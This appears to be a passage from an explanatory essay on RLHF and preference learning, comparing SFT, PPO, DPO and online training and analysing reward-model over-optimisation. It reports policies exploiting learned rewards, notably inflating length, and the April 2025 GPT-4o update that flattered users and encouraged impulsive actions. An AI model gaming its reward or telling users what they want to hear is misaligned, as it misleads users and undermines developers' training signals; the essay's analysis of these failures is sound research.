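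Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own mistakes. During SFT, the model predicts each token after a correct beginning that a person wrote. In use, it continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this standard argument applies to language models. It works for a robot that can learn to steer back onto the road, but a language model can't delete a token it has written. The objection is weaker for models that reason at length, because they can write that an earlier step was wrong and try again. Even when the model can't recover from its errors, reinforcement learning can make them less probable if the reward model recognises them, whereas demonstrations contain few such errors to learn from.

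Finally, a reward model makes it possible to train on instructions that no human has answered. Dubois and colleagues had 10,000 instructions with demonstrations, 10,000 for comparisons, and another 20,000 that had neither but could still be used for PPO. It is less certain how much such instructions help. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for training on a reward model's judgements, the win rate hardly changed. However, their prompts all asked for summaries, and extra instructions may help more when they introduce new kinds of request.

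### AlpacaFarm's comparison of methods

Dubois and colleagues tested several methods on the same base model, LLaMA 7B. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 demonstrations, then collected comparisons of the fine-tuned model's responses to another 10,000 instructions. For human comparisons, they used Mechanical Turk workers, keeping the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. The human comparisons cost $3,000.

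AlpacaFarm avoids that cost by simulating human annotators with the same 13 language-model judges it uses for evaluation, at about $6 per 1,000 judgements. To make the simulated comparisons as inconsistent as human ones, it uses the whole pool of judges and reverses 25% of their choices at random during training. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But its judgements were too consistent, and policies trained on them showed none of the over-optimisation that appeared with human comparisons.

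The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003. For the methods that learn from comparisons, the simulated column uses simulated annotators for both training and evaluation, and the human column uses people for both.

| Method | Separate reward model | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | No | 36.7 | 44.3 |
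| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | No | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Further SFT on the preferred responses | No | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | Yes | 35.6 | not tested |
| Expert iteration | Yes | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-1024 | Yes | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| DPO | No | 46.8 | not tested |
| PPO | Yes | 46.8 | 55.1 |

Best-of-1024 draws 1,024 responses to each instruction from the unchanged SFT policy and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on responses chosen this way, so that it only has to generate one response per instruction. Quark sorts responses into groups by reward and trains on the top group.

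SFT produced most of the improvement. With human judges, it accounted for about 38 of the 49 percentage points in win rate between the base model and PPO. Converting the win rates into reward differences with the Bradley–Terry model raises its share to about 85%. A developer with a base model and no other training should therefore start with demonstrations.

PPO then added another 11 points with human judges, and best-of-1024 added 6. Best-of-1024 involves no reinforcement learning, so its gain shows that the SFT policy could already write better responses than it usually did, and that the reward model could find them. Expert iteration, which imitates those responses, gained only 1.4 points over SFT, which is within the margin of error. Imitating the winner of each human comparison lowered the win rate. A winner may be the better of two poor responses, and training on it with the SFT loss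 doesn't teach the model what was wrong with the loser.

The results of Dubois and colleagues don't fully support their suggestion that learning a reward model may be an important ingredient. DPO matched PPO in simulation without a separate reward model, and Quark did no better than SFT despite having one. The experiment has no human result for DPO, so it can't show whether DPO would still match PPO with real annotators.

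The quality of the comparisons mattered as much as the method. When people judged the outputs of PPO policies, the policy trained on comparisons from AlpacaFarm's deliberately noisy simulated annotators won 43% of the time, slightly less than SFT. The policy trained on comparisons from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on human comparisons won 55%.

Some of PPO's gain may come from length. The average SFT response had 278 characters, while best-of-16 responses had 570 and PPO responses 637. (The paper gives the PPO figure in tokens, but the models could write at most 300 tokens, so it must mean characters.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named five in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list explaining each. Human and simulated annotators both tended to prefer longer responses. This preference also explains the implausible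 result that the 7B PPO model won slightly more often than ChatGPT with human judges, 55% to 53%. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. In a similar test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

### Why the reward model should be unnecessary

The success of methods with a reward model is puzzling, because a reward model contains no information that wasn't already in the comparisons and the network it started from. Under the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. Training a reward model is a way of processing the comparisons, and when the model scores new responses from the policy, it produces more labels but no more human judgements. So it seems that training the policy directly on the comparisons should work at least as well.

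Swamy and colleagues make this precise. Take a simplified problem with no reference policy, in which the policy maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the network can represent. Direct training uses $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and finds the policy that makes the comparisons most probable:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)-\log\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)\big)$$

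RLHF first fits a reward $\hat r$ to the comparisons with the same loss, then finds the best policy for $\hat r$, which gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Suppose the reward model can represent every function $\log\pi$ with $\pi$ in $\Pi$, and no others. The best-fitting reward is then $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. Since $e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$, the second step returns the same policy that direct training finds in one step.

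With a reference policy and a KL penalty, a similar argument shows that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the network can represent it. Neither result depends on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses. DPO can leave the probability of an unjudged response such as C far too high, and an equally flexible reward model can just as easily give C a very high score.

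### A controlled test on summaries

In practice the two approaches gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using an existing dataset of human comparisons. They compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses, with online training, which uses new responses from the policy being trained. They used the DPO loss for both to keep everything else equal.

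The offline policy learned directly from the human comparisons. For the online policy, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model and adding a single layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became a new comparison for DPO. The researchers trained both policies for the same number of steps with the same settings.

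Online training won consistently with GPT-4o as the judge, and its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 points across different amounts of data. It also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO, without any new human data. That policy also scored better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise, so the gain wasn't limited to GPT-4o's judgements.

The researchers then examined possible explanations for the gap. They claim to have shown that none of these fully accounts for the gap on its own, but not to have ruled any of them out.

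| Possible explanation | Evidence that it is incomplete |
|---|---|
| The policy's own responses are more informative | The labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they add no human judgements |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference policy | Both methods used the same regularisation and the gap remained |
| New responses make the optimisation easier | Both methods used the same optimiser, and many more prompts barely helped |
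| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO policy when every comparison came from the SFT model's summaries |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

Their preferred explanation is that a judge is simpler to learn than a writer. They compare it to learning a maze. To check a route, one only has to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze, one must know the right turn at every junction. A reward model scores a finished summary. A policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, so the score it gives a token must reflect everything that could follow. In the simplified problem, the correct score for the next token $y_t$ is

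$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }y_{\le t}}e^{r(x,y)},$$

where the sum covers every possible way of finishing the response. Even if $r$ is a simple function, $Q$ may be very complicated.

A simpler function usually takes fewer examples to learn. On this account, there are enough comparisons to learn a good reward model but too few to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the reward model, which takes a lot of computation but no more human data. The two-step method in effect searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches all policies. If this account is right, the two-step method's advantage over direct training would disappear with unlimited comparisons.

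It also predicts that the gap should disappear when writing is no harder than judging, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which left the policy almost nothing to plan. Online training then improved the DPO policy by about 1 point at most. Second, they replaced the usual standard of quality with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A judge must know the reference summary to compute this score, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

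Both results fit the explanation, though the ROUGE-L result could have another cause. The reward model didn't have the reference summaries for new posts, so it may just have scored summaries inaccurately, and an inaccurate reward model would help the policy little under any explanation.

### From summaries to general instructions

Summarising is a convenient test because the post contains the information the summary needs, and most readers can tell a good summary from a bad one. General instructions are more varied, and if the explanation is right, a reward model should help little with classification or one-word answers and more with a long story or plan. Swamy and colleagues expect larger gains on tasks that need longer planning, but they did not test any such tasks. For a specialised factual question, judging an answer may be nearly as hard as writing one.

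In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested offline and online training on requests people sent to ChatGPT. Every version started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same ready-made reward model. Offline DPO learned from responses written before training, while the other versions replaced them with new ones at regular intervals. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, adjusted for judges' preference for long responses.

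| Training | New responses | GPT-4 as judge (%) | GPT-4o as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 55.0 |

Using new responses made a large difference, and replacing them every ten steps worked about as well as replacing them every step. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less. Online DPO did better on this test, but GRPO did better on Arena-Hard, another set of instructions. With GPT-4o as judge, GRPO scored 54.3 on Arena-Hard, online DPO scored 50.4, and offline DPO scored 38.2.

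The advantage of online training therefore extends beyond summaries. The experiment doesn't test Swamy and colleagues' explanation for this advantage, because the offline policy also learned from the reward model's judgements. It does lend weight to an explanation they thought incomplete, that responses from the current policy are especially useful. The reward model had learned from data outside the experiment, so its judgement of each new response gave the online policy information that the offline policy never received.

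Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, separated the effect of the reward model from that of new responses. They trained a "golden" reward model to stand in for the latent reward, labelled dialogues with it, and then treated it as hidden. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, and DPO with three rounds of new responses reached 72.7%. A third method generated no new responses but trained a separate reward model and used its estimated probabilities as additional labels for the stored pairs, so that the policy could learn when one response was only slightly better than another. It reached 68.0%, about halfway between the other two.

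In this set-up, the separate reward model helped on its own, and new responses probably account for much of the remaining gain. The result may slightly overstate the benefit of reward models. The golden reward model generated its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which the separate reward model also assumed, and real people's preferences may not fit that model as well.

### Is writing really the obstacle?

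Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of Swamy and colleagues' account. Both groups start by observing that a DPO policy's implicit reward usually ranks responses less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same data. If this gap arose because the policy must learn both to write responses and to judge them, a policy should be unable to judge responses well on tasks where it can't write good ones.

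Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank responses accurately and still rarely write correct ones. Its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of at least $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=2\beta$, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference policy wrote a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new policy could achieve this ranking and still write one only about seven times in a billion.

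They confirmed this with the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which computer scientists believe is much harder to solve than to check. A small Pythia model never produced a correct route, though it learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than a separate reward model's 98.0%.

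The researchers' own explanation is that an implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. DPO raises the probability of particular tokens, so learning that "air scatters blue light" is a good answer may do little for a paraphrase with different words. A separate reward model works from the hidden state, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. In tests on six language models, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds of model, implicit rewards did as well or better.

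This weakens the claim that the difficulty of writing makes DPO policies poor judges. It doesn't settle whether the same difficulty makes them worse writers, because Razin and colleagues measured only how accurately the models ranked responses. Their route-finding model learned all it could about judging from the comparisons but still couldn't write an answer. Both explanations lead to similar advice for developers, because a separate reward model is usually the better judge of responses like those in the training data.

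### The case for simpler methods

The advantage of online methods isn't universal. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, compared three offline methods with four forms of reinforcement learning on a 7B model and found no consistent winner. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, these were some of the win rates against the SFT model:

| Method | Helpful and harmless dialogue (%) | General instructions (%) |
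|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3 | 69.1 |
| Offline IPO (identity preference optimisation) | 84.5 | 72.8 |
| PPO | 80.9 | 72.5 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 74.2 |

Offline DPO did better than PPO and GRPO on dialogue but worse than both on general instructions. All three were baselines for the paper's own method, which beat them, so the researchers had no particular stake in how the three ranked. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose result differed, used a highly rated reward model from outside their experiment, which may be one reason for the difference.

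He and colleagues also tracked DPO and GRPO during training. While the policy was close to the reference policy, DPO had the higher win rate for the same KL divergence. As training continued, DPO kept improving at predicting people's choices between stored responses, but its win rate peaked and then fell. GRPO's win rate did not fall over the range they tested. DPO may therefore be a good choice for modest adjustments but riskier for large changes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly advises against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly.

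Offline DPO also takes less compute, since it needs fewer networks than PPO and doesn't generate new responses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, offline DPO took 0.92 hours, while DPO with new responses took 2.67 hours. The saving matters less for small models. Dubois and colleagues report that most of their methods took under two hours on a 7B model, using one machine with eight GPUs.

Learning from a separate reward model carries a further risk when the labels are bad. Zhang and colleagues reversed some of the labels at random and repeated their test. With 30% reversed, DPO with new responses still beat offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% reversed, DPO with new responses fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO managed 37.6%. Labels that bad are close to random, so the policy was repeatedly training on the choices of a reward model that had learned almost nothing. The result shows that online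 training can amplify a reward model's errors, though human labels are normally much better than this.

Others argue that a small set of good demonstrations is enough. AlpacaFarm offers some support, since human judges found SFT on 52,000 demonstrations no better than SFT on 10,000. However, the smaller set was a portion of the same data, so the result doesn't show what careful selection could achieve. It can also support the opposite conclusion, because if more demonstrations of the same kind no longer help, further improvement has to come from somewhere else. In AlpacaFarm, it came from comparisons between answers.

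It is also possible to keep the demonstrations and change only how the model learns from them. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, object that SFT holds the model to the exact tokens of the human response. In their method, the model writes eight responses to each instruction, and another network converts each response, and the human one, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

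$$r(x,y,y^*)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}$$

Here $y^*$ is the demonstration and $E$ gives the embedding. A response with the same meaning in different words can score highly, and the method needs no comparisons or learned reward model.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on three base models and two sets of 100,000 demonstrations. In the result they emphasise, a 7B model trained with their method alone reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 26.3%, compared with 21.0% for SFT alone and 30.7% for SFT followed by their method. SFT followed by their method beat SFT alone in all six combinations of model and data, but their method alone did so in only four.

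On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit constraints that a program can check, SFT beat the paper's method in four of the six comparisons. The largest difference was for Llama 8B on one of the datasets, where SFT scored 58.4 and the paper's method scored 20.6, close to the base model's 18.0. Two texts can have similar meanings even if only one obeys a word limit, so a reward based on meaning may do little to encourage obeying the limit. When SFT was run before the paper's method, the score rose to 62.7.

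These results suggest that some of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from scoring the model's own responses, even when the only human data are demonstrations. They don't show that comparisons are unnecessary, because Wang and colleagues did not test their method against RLHF. As with imitation, the model also gets no credit for writing a better answer than the person did, because no response can score higher than an exact copy of the demonstration.

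## What goes wrong when the learned reward differs from the latent one?

In the sky example, the latent rewards were 2 for A (a correct sentence), 1 for B (a correct but rambling paragraph) and 0 for C (a false sentence). Suppose the reward model overrates length, so that it scores A and C correctly but gives B 2.5. The table shows how the best policy under these learned scores changes as the KL penalty's weight, β, gets smaller, with the same reference policy as before.

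| | A | B | C | KL divergence | Expected learned reward | Expected latent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| β = 2 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2.11 | 1.09 |
| β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.87 | under 0.01 | 0.41 | 2.43 | 1.12 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.95 | under 0.01 | 0.54 | 2.47 | 1.05 |

The learned reward rises at every step, but the latent reward peaks and then falls, a pattern called over-optimisation. A developer who sees only the learned reward would conclude that the last of the five policies is the best.

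### Why the latent reward rises before it falls

At first, writing fewer falsehoods is the change that most increases both rewards. By β = 1 the probability of C has dropped from 0.30 to 0.04, and nearly all of the lost probability has moved to B, which has a higher latent reward than C. With little of C left to remove, the policy can raise its score further mainly by writing B in place of A. Each such swap adds 0.5 to the learned reward but lowers the latent reward by 1.

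The general rule uses a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy for a given β, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[R]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(R,r).$$

Weakening the penalty raises the average latent reward as long as the learned and latent rewards have a positive covariance on the current policy's responses. In the example, the covariance is 0.57 under the reference policy, 0.03 at β = 1 and −0.05 at β = 0.5. It crosses zero near β = 0.86, where the average latent reward peaks. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result for the total change from the reference policy. Training raises the average of any property of the responses, such as length, exactly when that property has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy.

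A reward model can look accurate on the reference policy's responses and still misjudge the responses of a policy that has moved away from them. The error may also be in the reward for a very rare response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common responses and one that the policy writes 2% of the time. The rare response is the least acceptable of the three but has the highest learned reward. Only about 4% of random pairs from that policy would include it, so the error would have little effect on a test using ordinary comparisons, but training on the learned reward would make the policy write that response more often.

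An error in the reward model doesn't always produce this curve. If the reward model had given B 1.5, it would still have overrated the paragraph, but it would have ranked the three responses correctly, and the latent reward would have climbed towards 2. If instead the reference policy had written A 80% of the time and B the other 20%, a score of 2.5 for B would have lowered the latent reward from the first step. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about reward errors in general, and lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery among the possible curves.

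### Measuring the curve

Drawing such a curve for real people would take thousands of new judgements at many points in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised policies against these smaller models, and used the gold model to measure how the "latent" reward changed.

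Gold reward rose and then fell, both with PPO and with best-of-$n$ selection. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and gold reward measured from a starting value of zero, two formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Each method has its own $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the reward climbs at first and $b$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-$n$, with a gain of $a^2/4b$, and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-$n$, halving $b$ with $a$ unchanged doubles the maximum gain. The researchers acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then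 predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

As reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $b$ fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of size, so the peak came later and was higher. More training comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

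In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and at any given divergence the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Still, it is what one would expect if the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point and does not correct errors in the learned reward.

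### What later work has confirmed and revised

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape of the curve. The win rate of the DPO policy that He and colleagues tracked also peaked and then fell.

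Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, of which a fraction $p$ suit any given prompt. Whatever the method, a policy that learned from $M$ comparisons and has a divergence of at most $K$ can then gain no more than

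$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

When $K$ is the smaller term, the ceiling grows as $\sqrt{K}$, which matches the growth Gao and colleagues saw early in training. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. Adding data helps slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%.

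Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root. They also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they leave that test for later work.

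### Noisy annotators

A gold model gives the same answer every time, but people don't. Dubois and colleagues tested whether this matters by using PPO, best-of-$n$ and expert iteration to optimize increasingly hard against reward models trained on three kinds of label. Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with AlpacaFarm's deliberately noisy simulated labels, but did not fall with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt.

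The researchers measured inconsistency by how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others. This happened 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulation and only 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which leaves more errors for the policy to exploit. Randomly reversing some labels seemed enough to bring back over-optimisation, though over-optimisation was strongest when they also used all 13 simulated judges. If a developer tuned a method on the consistent GPT-4 judge, the results would suggest training for much longer than human labels can support. They would also rank best-of-1024 far above PPO, although people preferred PPO.

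However, noise can't be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues' labels contained no noise and their gold reward still fell. Consistent labels may only delay the peak, and the GPT-4 curve might have started to fall if training had continued. The same GPT-4 prompt also judged the finished policies in that test, so any systematic bias it had, such as a preference for long answers, counted as quality.

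### Moving away from the comparisons

If a reward model's errors were just random noise, over-optimisation would be fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the learned reward is the latent reward $R$ plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of learned reward then raises the latent reward by $\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$ points on average. With equal variances that is half a point, so the latent reward rises more slowly than the learned one but doesn't fall. To explain an actual fall, they point mainly to distribution shift. The reward model was trained on the SFT policy's responses, and training moves the policy towards different kinds of responses, on which nobody has checked the scores.

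Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Suppose the SFT policy's responses are mostly short, and the longer of two is nearly always more informative. The reward model may then learn that longer is better at any length, and a policy trained on it will keep adding text long after it stops helping. They report seeing this in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to requests that called for short ones. AlpacaFarm's PPO responses were more than twice as long as the SFT responses, which also put them well outside the range of lengths its annotators had compared.

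Length bias can also come from the annotators. If they prefer longer responses, as AlpacaFarm's did, a reward model that favours length may be predicting their preferences correctly. More comparisons from the same people would then reinforce the bias, though they would fix the kind described above. The learned reward has weaknesses besides length bias. In the DPO experiments, weaker models relied more on length, but correcting for length in the objective didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

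*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows that comparison data does little to determine the learned reward once the policy shifts. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models on the same data, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, so that test could not have shown which one to trust. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. The researchers also tracked the models' rankings during RLHF on the summarisation task, and found that agreement declined as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty.

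### Retraining on the policy's own responses

The direct way to address distribution shift is to update the reward model. Lang and colleagues try to do this without new human judgements, with a method called reward learning on policy. They run RLHF once as usual, have the trained policy write ten responses to each instruction, use these responses to help retrain the reward model, and then train a new policy from the SFT model.

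The first of two variants uses the responses without labelling them. It treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of the same content and adds a term to the reward model's loss:

$$-I(z_1;z_2)+D(z_1,z_2)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the network's internal representations of the two responses, $I$ measures how well one predicts the other, and $D$ is a symmetrised KL divergence between their distributions. The method aims to keep what the responses have in common and discard superficial differences. But two responses to the same instruction can also differ in quality, which a reward model has to detect. The method keeps the ordinary comparison loss and depends on it to preserve that information.

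The second variant creates new comparisons. A smaller language model groups the ten responses by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, it is treated as correct. Its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. A request for a scientific explanation of why the sky is blue met this threshold, with 60% of its responses in one group, while a question about what fruit to add to a fruit salad fell short at 20%. The method relies on the policy's most common answer being right, so if most of the ten responses said that the sky reflects the sea, the reward model would be trained to prefer that explanation.

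On AlpacaFarm's instructions, the first variant had a human win rate of 56.5% and the second 57.4%, against PPO's 55.1%. Both variants also beat PPO with simulated judges on three sets of instructions, so the effect is probably real. The human result is weak evidence for it because PPO's figure has a standard error of 1.7 points and comes from Dubois and colleagues' earlier evaluation, and different people may have judged the two variants.

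The gain may also not have come from a more accurate reward. The invented comparisons agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the old reward model labelled pairs of the policy's responses by itself, the agreement was 56%. Retraining on those labels already raised the simulated win rate from 46.8% to 48.9%, compared with 50.2% for the full method. The preferred responses in the invented data averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. In the example the paper gives, the second variant's policy wrote a longer answer than either PPO or the first variant. If judges favour length, a method that strengthens the length bias can raise win rates without increasing the latent reward.

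### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

New human comparisons of the latest policy's responses can correct errors that no reuse of old data can. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough forecast of the benefit. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, and if $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final reward is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

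The last term is the gain, and it grows slowly. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\,bd$, and going from three to four adds $0.29\,bd$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small policy, with a gold model in place of people. After the first round, pushing the divergence past about 200 drove the gold reward below its starting level. After four rounds the gold reward stayed positive, though some over-optimisation remained and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the policy from the SFT model each time. A policy that had already over-optimised was hard to recover because its responses had too little variety for further training to work with. The formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, which does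 not hold when the policy is restarted, so these results support its prediction of diminishing returns only qualitatively.

A developer can train an ensemble of reward models on the same data, without collecting new comparisons, and distrust scores on which the models disagree. Suppose three reward models give B 2.5, 1.2 and 0.9, and all give A 2. Taking the lowest score for each response ranks A above B again. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this rule, and another that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score, with five reward models and 25% of the labels reversed. Both rules eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-$n$ over the range tested. For PPO they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without visibly hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2,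 which hurt performance.

Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the reward models' scores are on a common level, but training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant for each instruction. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They found that ensembles helped, and helped more when the members came from different pretraining runs, but did not eliminate the problem. Policies trained for helpfulness still overused stock formats, and those trained for good summaries still wrote too much, because every member made the same mistake. For example, if all three reward models gave B at least 2.5, taking the minimum would change nothing.

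The more optimistic result came from a set-up in which a gold model supplied the labels, so whatever that model overrated counted as good by definition. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and read the outputs, so their conclusion is the better guide to practice. Ensembles deal with errors that vary between training runs, but to fix errors that come from the comparisons themselves, a developer has to change the comparisons.

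### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An error of this last kind affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week by OpenAI's count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday the 27th by changing the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

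OpenAI trains such models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the causes, so the role of the thumbs data is plausible but has not been measured.

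The people pressing the buttons were the users themselves, so unlike InstructGPT's labelers, they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. The signal was still misleading. Someone may sincerely approve of an answer when they read it, even if it serves them badly later. Gao and colleagues had explicitly set this problem aside. Their experiments measure the gap between the reward model and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

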